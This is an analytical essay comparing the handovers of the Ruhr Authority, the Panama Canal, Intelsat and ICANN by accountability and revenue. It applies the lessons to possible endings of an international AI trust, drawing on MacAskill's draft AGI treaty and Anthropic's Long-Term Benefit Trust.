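| Controller | Who must be informed | Who can remove the controllers | Who can block or overturn a decision | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruhr Authority, 1949–1952 | Member governments | Each government, for its own delegate | Governments with eight of the fifteen votes | Nobody; governments paid its costs |
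| Coal and Steel Community, from 1952 | The Assembly and the public | The Assembly, by two-thirds | A court; ministers, for some decisions | The Community, from a levy |
| Panama Canal Commission, 1979–1999 | Congress; the board's Panamanian members | The US president | The board's American majority; Congress | The Commission, for its costs; Panama, by the ton |
| Panama Canal Authority, from 1999 | Panama's legislature and public | The president, cabinet and legislature, mostly as terms end | The legislature, on the budget; voters, on new locks | Panama's treasury, after costs |
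| Intelsat as a treaty organization, 1973–2001 | Member states and their operators | The operators, through the governors | A large enough group of governors | The operators |
| Intelsat as a company, from 2001 | Shareholders and regulators; ITSO, by contract | Shareholders | Regulators and courts; arbitrators, for ITSO | Shareholders and creditors |
| ICANN under NTIA, until 2016 | NTIA, on root zone changes; the public, on policy | Nobody outside ICANN, though NTIA could replace it as operator | NTIA, on root zone changes | ICANN |
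| ICANN alone, from 2016 | The public; the five constituencies, on request | Three or four of the five constituencies | The constituencies; review panels and courts | ICANN |

### The Ruhr

The Coal and Steel Community is the clearest case of broader accountability. The Ruhr Authority answered only to its member governments, each of which chose its own delegate, and it had no profits to distribute. The Community added a court and an assembly, and its High Authority had to publish an annual report. The Community kept the revenue from its levy on coal and steel firms.

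The Ruhr handover broadened accountability within the six member countries but narrowed it outside them. Britain and the United States lost six votes between them, and power moved from governments to nine unelected officials. The Assembly was only a step closer to voters, since its members came from national parliaments. But Schuman had offered membership to other European countries, so Britain could have joined, and the controls it gave up were already weakening. West Germany went from three votes in fifteen over its own coal to an equal place among six members.

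### The Panama Canal

The canal passed from one nation's control to another's. The American president, Congress and the board's American majority had power over the Panama Canal Commission, while Panama's politicians and voters have power over the Panama Canal Authority. Tolls used to cover the canal's costs and modest payments to Panama, but now about half of the revenue goes to Panama's treasury.

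The Panama Canal's handover hardly changed the number of nations with a say, but it made accountability more democratic. Panamanians had lived beside the canal for most of a century with little or no control over it. In 2006 they voted directly on its expansion, which Americans had never done.

Shipping companies could reply that accountability became narrower for them. The Commission set tolls only to cover its costs, which probably protected users better than a seat on the board would have. The Authority charges what the passage is worth, and no court enforces the Neutrality Treaty's promise of just and reasonable tolls. This objection is strongest for American shippers, whose government lost control of the canal just before tolls began to rise, and weaker for a Japanese or Chilean shipping line, which had no vote before 1999 either. The canal's managers are still accountable to one nation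 and not to its users, but that nation is now Panama, which provides the land and the fresh water.

### Intelsat

Intelsat's conversion privatized accountability. After 2001, the right to elect the directors and take the profits came from owning shares, not from using the satellites, and that right passed to private equity firms and then to creditors. Regulators could attach conditions to Intelsat's licenses, and ITSO could begin an arbitration it could barely afford.

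But the old Intelsat was never very public. The largest operators dominated the board, poor countries had little say, and nobody could sue the organization. The private company that replaced it could be sued, and its customers had more alternatives every year. On this view, competition made Intelsat more accountable than the treaty had.

That is probably right for a broadcaster on a busy route, but mostly wrong for the operators in poor countries whom ITSO was supposed to protect. Those operators lost equal prices at the conversion and a contractual price ceiling later, and they were the customers least able to switch to another supplier.

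### ICANN

ICANN answers to more groups than it did before 2016, but people with the time and money to take part have the most influence over it. Before the transition, NTIA held the main outside power over ICANN, and the public could only read and comment. ICANN has kept its fees both before and after the transition.

ICANN now has extensive duties to inform the public. Its bylaws require it to publish most board resolutions within two business days of a meeting. For policies that substantially affect the internet or other parties, the minutes must record the board's reasons and each director's vote. Much of this openness predates the transition. The more important changes are in the middle two columns of the table.

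In *ICANN, Inc* (2009), Mueller found that nobody could vote ICANN's board out, that users had no competing system to move to, and that outside legal control was weak. He also noted that the board could change its own bylaws almost at will and had done so at least twice a year. The 2016 reforms gave the constituencies power over directors and bylaws and strengthened outside review. *Annex 04* (2016), one of the CCWG-Accountability recommendations behind the reforms, describes the review panels' rulings as enforceable in any court that recognizes international arbitration. There is still no competing system, so the manager of .fr, for example, has no other root zone of comparable reach to join.

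#### The case that the transition privatized a public function

*Legitimacy, Power, and Inequalities in the Multistakeholder Internet Governance*, a 2020 book by Palladino and Santaniello, makes the most detailed case against this verdict. Hill's favorable review, *Multistakeholder Internet Governance Still Doesn't Live Up to Its PR*, reports that the book classifies 56 of the transition plan's drafters, "a vast majority", as representing technical and operational interests. US citizens held 20 of the 90 seats. Outsiders could speak but not vote, under rules they had not helped to write, and participants with funding and time had more influence. The book concludes that the transition "ratified the ownership of an essential public function by a private corporation". Oppermann's review, titled after the book, quotes the finding that civil society was "a very marginal voice".

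These counts are good evidence about the drafting, but they do not establish who gained power from the plan. Americans held under a quarter of the seats, whereas one American agency had previously had sole power to approve root zone changes. Hill, a critic of ICANN who used to work for ICANN's main intergovernmental rival, the International Telecommunication Union, accepts that ICANN does its technical job.

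Still, some of the imbalance carried over. Civil society groups share the constituency for generic domains with the companies that sell those domains, so they have no vote of their own in the Empowered Community. The bylaws also bar anyone from challenging the industry's agreements in force on 1 October 2016, or later ones that closely follow the same model, on the ground that they exceed ICANN's mission. Challenges on other grounds are still possible.

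A more basic objection is that an elected government gave way to groups that no general electorate had chosen. CircleID's *The Multi-Stakeholder Mirage*, a 2026 opinion piece by the businessman Lu Heng, distinguishes a stakeholder, whom a decision affects, from a principal, who authorizes it. He points out that ICANN's March 2026 meeting had 2,195 attendees and an average of 47 in the room per session, and that ICANN's users' committee has fifteen members for billions of users. His company leases internet addresses, so he has an interest in limiting the authority of the bodies that set policy for them.

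His figures do refute any claim that ICANN represents the world's internet users. But most users were outside the United States, and NTIA had no mandate from them either. In Grant and Keohane's terms, the transition replaced a narrow but real form of delegation with participation that was wider but weaker.

#### What participants think

Surveys can show whether the people involved accept the exchange. For *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN*, Jongen and Scholte (2021) interviewed 529 people in internet governance between October 2018 and July 2019, asking them to rate their confidence in the way ICANN worked from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high).

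| Group | People interviewed | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ICANN staff | 132 | 3.11 |
| ICANN board members | 30 | 3.00 |
| Participants in ICANN's constituencies | 305 | 2.45 |
| People active in internet governance but not in ICANN | 62 | 2.18 |

Confidence in ICANN is therefore lower among people further from the organization. In a parallel survey of 860 political and social leaders in six countries and in international organizations, 49.7 percent had no opinion of ICANN. Those who did gave it an average of 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 3, which placed it fifth among fourteen global institutions, slightly ahead of the World Bank. The average was 1.93 among American leaders, 1.29 among South Africans and 1.27 among Filipinos.

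Jongen and Scholte found no statistically reliable difference between sectors in how happy participants were with ICANN, though we might expect companies to be the happiest if they had captured it. The domain name industry averaged 2.45, civil society 2.39 and government officials 2.58. But people who had given up on ICANN were unlikely to be in the sample, because it was drawn largely from regular attendees.

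In the same interviews, 48.4 percent of the 467 insiders said fluent English speakers had the greatest possible advantage in influence, and 40.3 percent said the same of the Global North over the Global South (Jongen and Scholte 2022, *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance*). The makeup of the sample supports their view, since it included 120 white men over forty from the Global North with advanced English and only five younger women of color from the Global South without advanced English.

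Yet of the inequalities people perceived, only the gap between North and South was clearly associated with lower confidence in ICANN. Only four people mentioned unequal time and money when explaining a low rating, but this is weak evidence that time and money don't matter, since everyone in the sample had managed to attend at least three of nine recent meetings.

Each step up in satisfaction with ICANN's accountability procedures multiplied the odds of higher confidence by about 3.6, compared with 1.8 for satisfaction with its work on technical stability. That seems to favor the 2016 reforms, but the interviews took place years before any constituency petitioned to overturn a board decision, so people were rating powers that nobody had tried to use in this way. There was also no equivalent survey from before 2016, so we cannot tell whether the transition raised confidence. High confidence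 among regular participants is also what we would see if Mueller's warning about participation without power were right.

### Which features went with broader accountability?

All four successors were at least partly in place before the transfer, so early preparation cannot explain why the results differ. ICANN had run the IANA functions for years, Panama had created its Authority, the Community's treaty was already in force, and Intelsat's company took over a working organization. Preparation helped keep ships, calls and domain names moving, but it did not determine whom the successor would serve, for which the timing of the checks on the successor mattered more. NTIA did not leave until ICANN had adopted its new bylaws. A contract also set out Intelsat's public duties from the start, but it left ITSO's budget open to negotiation after twelve years, when the members had no way to withhold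 the satellites.

Each case also had a named group with rights against the successor, though some of these rights were much more useful than others. ITSO could take Intelsat to arbitration, but its income came from the company it was supervising. ICANN avoids that problem because it must pay the Empowered Community's legal costs, but most constituencies had less reason than the users' committee to fight over the delayed reviews. A coal company in the Coal and Steel Community could sue over an order that harmed it without persuading anybody else to join. Rights seem to work best when the people harmed by a decision can use them alone and can afford to do so. A company can bring a case to independent review at ICANN by itself, but may spend millions on it.

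Where the revenue went matches the verdicts most closely. It stayed with a public or nonprofit body in the three cases where accountability became broader or more democratic, and went to investors in the case where accountability became private. A plausible reason is that investors can replace directors who put public duties ahead of profit. But the match is partly true by definition, because the test includes who receives the money, which counts against a successor with private owners. Public revenue also did not guarantee good accountability. The Panama Canal Commission's income was public, but Panamanians still could not control the Commission.

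### Could something else explain the results?

Four cases cannot prove much, especially when chosen because they are well known. Each ended in a completed, well-documented handover. The comparison leaves out stewards that never gave up control and successors that collapsed early, so it cannot show how often handovers succeed. The verdicts also depend on whose interests count. A reader who cares most about users would rate Panama lower, and one who cares most about elected governments would rate ICANN lower.

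Intelsat was the only one of the four to become an investor-owned company, perhaps more because of competition than because of any decision about its design. The conversions of Inmarsat and Eutelsat support this explanation. Governments can sell a satellite network when rivals exist and investors want to buy it. But nobody could build another Panama Canal at a reasonable price, and a second root zone would be of little use until most networks adopted it.

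The Cold War may explain some of the differences too. In its early years, the United States had reason to want a strong West Germany, which helped end the one-sided control of the Ruhr. When it ended, the United States had one less reason to support cheap satellite service for poor countries. The Cold War explains less about Panama, because the United States agreed in 1977 to leave, though the Soviet collapse probably made it easier to close the bases on time. Fear of control by authoritarian governments still influenced ICANN's transition, a quarter of a century after the Cold War.

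Comparing the three satellite organizations partly separates the effects of design from those of circumstances, because they did similar work and became companies at about the same time. Each left behind a small public body to supervise the new company. Inmarsat's supervisor receives its whole budget at the beginning of each year, and Eutelsat's has repeatedly revised its agreement with the company, while Intelsat's supervisor, ITSO, spent years fighting for its income. Competition can explain why the organizations became companies, but not why their supervisors fared so differently. Design probably explains some of that difference. Debt may explain the rest, because Intelsat was less than a year from bankruptcy when it cut ITSO's funding, and a company in that position may stop paying regardless of its contract.

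## How could these cases guide the winding down of an AI trust?

When governments founded Intelsat in 1964, they agreed to renegotiate its terms within a few years. Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote the Intelsat study together, have suggested that governments could do something similar for AI. They imagine an "Intelsat for AGI", an international project to build artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that can match the most capable people at practically all economically valuable mental work.

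Hadshar and MacAskill argue that Intelsat shows allied governments can build a commercially and strategically important technology together, and quickly. The founders negotiated the interim agreements in two years, and the satellites reached every continent by 1969. The United States had the money and technology to build a system alone but gained more by having partners. Hadshar and MacAskill think Intelsat deserves as much attention as the usual models, the Manhattan Project and the physics laboratory CERN, though they don't claim that an international project is the best way to develop AGI.

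They also acknowledge that they concentrate on Intelsat's early years and do not consider later developments in detail. They briefly attribute the 2001 conversion to competition and the end of the Cold War. That is reasonable in a paper about how to start a project, but the debt, the bankruptcy and ITSO's struggle for money all came later. Governments that copied only early Intelsat would have no guidance on protecting the public if they later sold the project.

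### A draft treaty with no expiry date

MacAskill went further in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note for the research group Forethought that includes a draft treaty in plain English. He calls the note work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to develop AGI.

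The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the votes, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Other countries and companies could buy up to 23 percent, though companies would get no votes. The last 10 percent would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that had not trained very large models without permission or attacked members. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone.

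Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. Several of these could end the project or change who controls it, including publishing a model's weights, passing its intellectual property to private companies, and amending the treaty. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computers can run it. The other members would have only 48 percent of the votes, so they could not do any of these things without American agreement.

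MacAskill is less clear about how easily the United States could pass major decisions. In his summary, two-thirds of the founding members must also consent to a major decision, but the draft treaty omits this condition. Without it, the United States could win over a few countries that had bought shares and outvote all the other founders. He also doesn't explain how to count equity that carries no votes. If only the founders' equity counted, the American share would be 52 out of 67, or 78 percent, enough to make major decisions alone.

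The draft has no expiry date, but it does call itself an interim arrangement. Its promise of permanent terms is much thinner than Intelsat's.

| | Intelsat's interim agreement, 1964 | MacAskill's draft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Report by 1 January 1969, then a conference within three months | New terms within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever is sooner |
| Who calls the talks | The United States | No provision |
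| Minimum content of the new terms | Open to all members of the International Telecommunication Union; protection for investments; a say in policy for everyone | No provision |
| If the talks fail | The interim terms continue | No provision |

It would also be hard to agree on when the five-year period starts. MacAskill defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can, so an extremely capable but expensive system would not count. An expert committee would decide if necessary, but he doesn't say who would appoint it. Because the United States would benefit from the interim terms, it would have a reason to argue that AGI had not arrived, much as the Commerce Department could always find that ICANN wasn't ready. The 2045 deadline limits the delay, but there is no penalty for missing it, so the United States would probably keep its majority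 if talks failed.

He does propose physical safeguards. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and divide the means of unlocking them among the nine founders, so that at least six would have to cooperate. The leaders of every founding country could also shut down the project's data centers, half of which would be in the United States. He designed these measures to stop the United States from seizing the project, but they would also give the other founders something to bargain with when the interim terms were renegotiated.

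### Anthropic's trust

The AI company Anthropic already has a trust with real power over it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described the trust's original design, in which trustees hold a special class of shares, Class T, that lets them elect a gradually increasing number of directors.

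On 26 October 2026, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. The trust's shares carry no right to profits, and the trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. But a company formed by Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

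The trust does fairly well on who can remove the directors, but badly on who can remove the trustees. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. This makes them like the trustees of the school in the earlier example, except that they have no financial control over what they supervise.

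#### How could the trust end?

The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders have to rely on other documents. Before the application, loops found that Anthropic's certificate of incorporation allowed the Class T share to become an ordinary share only if the trust consented and large majorities of several other classes of shareholders agreed. Any way of closing the trust without its consent would therefore have to be in the trust agreement. The post presumes that a large enough majority of shareholders can close it this way, but this is a guess.

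The application gives founders and employees more say. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator on AI, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders leave. If he is right, the trust's power will depend for some years on the people it is supposed to check, and could then become much stronger.

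Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the trust's shares. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, quotes the company's aim to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If someone with no duty to humanity acquired the Class T stock, directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public purpose. Once most founders had left and their special share was gone, directors would serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. Panama staggered its canal directors' terms for a similar reason, but its constitution also forbids selling the canal.

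The duty to the public purpose is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because under Delaware law only stockholders who own a minimum amount of stock, not the public, can sue directors for failing to balance the company's interests properly. In Intelsat's case, a promise with no well-funded enforcer did not last. According to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the pressure for profits after the share sale will probably test the company's commitment.

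Anthropic's plans cover ways the trust might lose its power, but not how it would complete its work. The Panama Canal Commission knew that it had to train its replacement by 1999. Anthropic's trustees are there to guard the company's purpose, and nobody has publicly named a person or institution that should eventually take over from them.

### One trust, four ways to end it

Suppose five governments set up an AI trust. It owns two large data centers and the weights of one very capable model, and it earns $40 billion a year by selling access. A private laboratory trains and runs the model under contract. After costs, $10 billion a year remains, which the governments divide equally. The trust could end in any of the ways the four historical stewards did.

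| Form of handover | Successor | Weights and data centers | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the successor meets conditions, as with ICANN | The laboratory, reorganized as a nonprofit | The laboratory already runs them and no longer needs approval to release a model | The nonprofit |
| On a fixed date, as in Panama | An international agency named at the start | The agency receives both, in working order | The agency, with payments to the host countries |
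| Conversion into a company, as with Intelsat | A company that the five governments own at first | The company owns both | Shareholders |
| Replacement by a wider body, as in the Ruhr | A community of states with a court and an assembly | Members may keep them, but common rules cover every member's models | A levy on AI companies |

#### When conditions are met

The laboratory would be the natural successor, because it would already have the staff and the knowledge, as ICANN did. But the governments would probably stay too long. The Commerce Department repeatedly extended its agreements with ICANN even though it earned nothing from them, and each of these governments would lose $2 billion a year by leaving. They could also justify a delay easily, because a laboratory fit to run one model might not be fit to run the next, whereas ICANN's technical work changed little between 1998 and 2016.

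Transferring control automatically after a set time would stop the delay, but it might give a dangerous model to an organization that wasn't ready. Removing the reward for staying would be safer. From an agreed date, the $10 billion could go into a fund for the successor, and the governments could stay only by paying to do so. Before leaving, they would also have to settle who could remove the laboratory's directors, because NTIA lost its bargaining power when its contract ended.

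#### On a fixed date

A deadline would work better if everyone knew the successor in advance, as they did in Panama. The countries hosting the data centers would own the land but have no better claim to the model than anyone else. So the founders would have to create a successor agency and let its future staff work at the trust, as Panamanians worked at the Commission.

The equipment would be a bigger problem. A canal lock can last a century, but AI chips are out of date within a few years. A trust that had to hand over control in 2050 would have little reason to buy new chips in 2047, and might leave its successor two buildings full of outdated ones. The Panama treaty required the canal to be in working order and free of debt. An AI treaty would need a more exact standard, such as computing capacity equal to at least a set share of what the leading private companies have.

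The successor might also be unfit to take over on the handover date. Noriega ruled Panama when a Panamanian was about to become canal administrator, and an American invasion removed him from power. The founders could allow one short postponement, decided by countries that had nothing to gain from the trust's survival.

#### As a company

Each government would receive a fifth of the shares. If investors valued the company at twenty times its yearly surplus, it would be worth $200 billion, and a government with a budget deficit could raise $40 billion by selling its stake. Intelsat's shareholders sold the company three and a half years after its conversion to private equity firms, which loaded it with debt, and new owners might do the same to this company. In a bankruptcy, the weights might be its most valuable asset, and the creditors would want to sell them to the highest bidder.

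The governments could leave a residual body to supervise promises of safety and equal access. ITSO's experience suggests giving this body its own money at the start, while the members still control the assets. One week of the trust's revenue, about $770 million, would earn roughly $31 million a year at 4 percent interest, more than twenty times ITSO's budget. Governments should also write the promises into the company's licenses, because regulators enforced Intelsat's duties more effectively than ITSO did.

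#### Under a wider body

This ending would bring the most accountability, if the Ruhr is a guide, but it would be the hardest to arrange. The five governments would have to put their own companies under the same rules as everybody else. France agreed to this in 1951 partly because it was about to lose its special rights over the Ruhr anyway. A country with a growing lead in AI would have no such reason, and if it stayed out, the community would govern only the weaker models. Members might also refuse to use the community's strongest powers in a crisis, as members of the European Coal and Steel Community did when unsold coal piled up in 1958.

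The Ruhr Authority kept some powers until its successor was ready to use them, and an AI trust could do something similar. During the transition, the trust and its successor could each have the right to switch a model off, but releasing a new one would need the consent of both. This would avoid a gap in which nobody could stop a model, and prevent a laboratory from getting permission from the more lenient body alone.

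### Where the comparison breaks down

The biggest difference is that people can copy a model's weights. The United States couldn't keep a copy of the canal when it left Panama. But a model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. A departing steward could hand over the weights and keep a copy, and no inspector could prove that it hadn't. MacAskill's divided keys would help, but the project would have to unlock the weights to run the model, and somebody might copy them then.

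Data centers are easier to check than copies of a model because they are large and use a great deal of electricity. They also matter more over time, since whoever has the chips and the skilled staff can train a better model. Like the Panama Canal, they are a valuable physical asset that can be handed over. But an old model may remain dangerous even when newer ones exist, so transferring the data centers would not make a secret copy harmless.

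Because weights can be copied, an AI trust could also end by publishing them and closing, an option none of the four stewards had. The nearest precedent is Landsat, whose images the US government eventually gave away at little risk. Publishing a powerful model would give it to criminals and hostile governments as well, and nobody could take it back, so MacAskill is right to make it a major decision.

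#### Military value

According to Hadshar, Intelsat could remain commercial because militaries built their own classified satellite systems. She expects AGI to have far greater military uses than satellites, in intelligence, cyber operations, drones and weapons research. That would make governments less willing to share it, and export controls could make sharing illegal.

Her answer is to limit full membership to a few trusted allies, such as the five English-speaking countries that already share intelligence. This would make a project easier to start but harder to end, because a broader successor would have to include countries that the founders had shut out for security reasons. The canal is the better precedent because the United States gave it up only after securing a permanent right to defend it, and the two countries are still arguing over what that right means. The founders of an AI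 trust would probably ask for similar rights, and should at least name a court to interpret them.

#### Time and bargaining power

Twenty years was a sensible period for training the Panama Canal's lockmasters, but it might be far too long for AI. MacAskill considers the possibility that American leaders come to expect an "intelligence explosion", in which the economy might double every year. At that rate, the economy would grow 32-fold during five years of interim control after AGI. He thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet, in which case a five-year period would look less alarming.

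The steward's position could also improve while it waited. The old stewards mostly gave up control that was becoming less valuable to them, and in 1964 the United States gave up later influence over Intelsat in exchange for early control because it expected its lead in satellites to shrink. An AI trust might find its resource more valuable every year, which would make a promise to share power later harder to keep. Hadshar and MacAskill recognize that the United States might refuse the bargain if it expected its dominance to grow.

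The United States depends on allies for AI much more than it did for satellites, because a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the most advanced chips and a Dutch one, ASML, makes machines needed to produce them. This gives the allies leverage, but they could lose it if the United States built its own industry or had already bought enough chips.

This is a strong argument for transferring power in stages from the beginning, while the other members still have something to withhold. For example, if the American share of the votes in MacAskill's project fell by two percentage points a year, it would take six years to drop from 52 percent to 40 percent, the limit Intelsat adopted in 1973, and no further negotiation would be needed. The United States could still block major decisions with 40 percent, but it would be less likely to sign such a treaty. MacAskill chose 52 percent because he thought it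 politically feasible.

### Could anyone govern AI after the trust?

Milton Mueller, the historian of ICANN, doubts that states can control AI, either separately or together. In his interview with Hendrix, he argued that AI runs on a global infrastructure that no single country can control, and that states are too nationalistic and militaristic to cooperate. He gave the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese model that governments may want to keep out but anybody can copy because its developer published it. He doesn't see private multistakeholder bodies as an easy alternative, because he doesn't think they can impose hard rules on some of these activities. He said he didn't know where the answer would come from.

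Mueller is persuasive about models that are already public, but less so about the next generation, because training the largest models takes huge numbers of chips from very few suppliers. MacAskill's treaty relies on this. It would require approval for any training run of more than 10²⁷ calculations, and countries that refused to comply would lose access to AI-related trade. But the plan needs the chip-producing countries and the United States to agree, and Mueller mainly doubts that states will. If he is right, governments may never create an AI trust of this kind, or may create one and find no acceptable successor.

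ICANN shows that a body independent of governments can coordinate something global, so people in internet governance have asked whether it could be a model for governing AI. Chris McElroy asked readers 21 questions about this in CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*. Charles Mok, a trustee of the Internet Society and a member of the committee that nominates ICANN directors, answered in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* that the two fields were too different for one to copy the other.

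Mok's main reason is that domain names have to be unique. Everybody wants a name to lead to the same place, so it makes sense for one organization to coordinate the list and charge fees to pay for its work. But people want many competing AI models, and many governments want one of their own. He asked whether any sane person wanted "one world, one AI". He thought AI governance should borrow only the idea of making decisions from the bottom up and sharing power with civil society.

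Sophia Bekele, the applicant for .africa who has criticized ICANN's reviews, replied in March 2026 that Mok had presented ICANN as a potential model and ignored its record. She argued that ICANN's narrow technical mandate is unsuited to a technology that affects jobs, elections and war. Mok answered on 7 March that she had misread him and that he had meant ICANN "cannot be a model for AI governance". His article supports his account.

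Mok and Bekele agree about the model but disagree about ICANN. Mok says that ICANN at least included civil society from the beginning, which he thinks is not true of AI, though he admits that on his most cynical days he might call its role decorative. Bekele rejects that word because she thinks the review cases show that the system shut civil society out even when it won. Bekele has a personal stake in the lost domain, as Mok does in the institution. The Global Network Initiative's *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance* takes a position close to Mok's and recommends learning from internet governance without imitating it.

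Mok's point about uniqueness implies that an AI trust's successor could never be as independent of governments as ICANN is. Networks use ICANN's root zone because a rival one would be of little use to them, so ICANN doesn't need a government to protect its position. The AI successor would have a monopoly only if states banned everyone else from training comparable models, as MacAskill proposes, and it would need those states to enforce the ban.

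MacAskill's plan would not satisfy Bekele, who wants the Global South to help write the rules for AI. He admits that his list of founders is unjust to most of the world's population but defends it as perhaps the only feasible one. Countries in good standing would share 5 percent of the equity equally and another 5 percent by population. India, with about 18 percent of the world's people, would get roughly 0.9 percent of the equity. A board seat would require more than 1 percent of the investment, so India would have to invest to get one.

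She also wants a forum that can examine misconduct by anyone in an organization, not only its board, and that gives successful claimants a real remedy. A real remedy would matter even more for AI than for domain names. The dispute over .web lasted about eight years, and its worst effect on the public was to delay a new domain. A court supervising the successor to an AI trust might have to order a dangerous model offline within hours.
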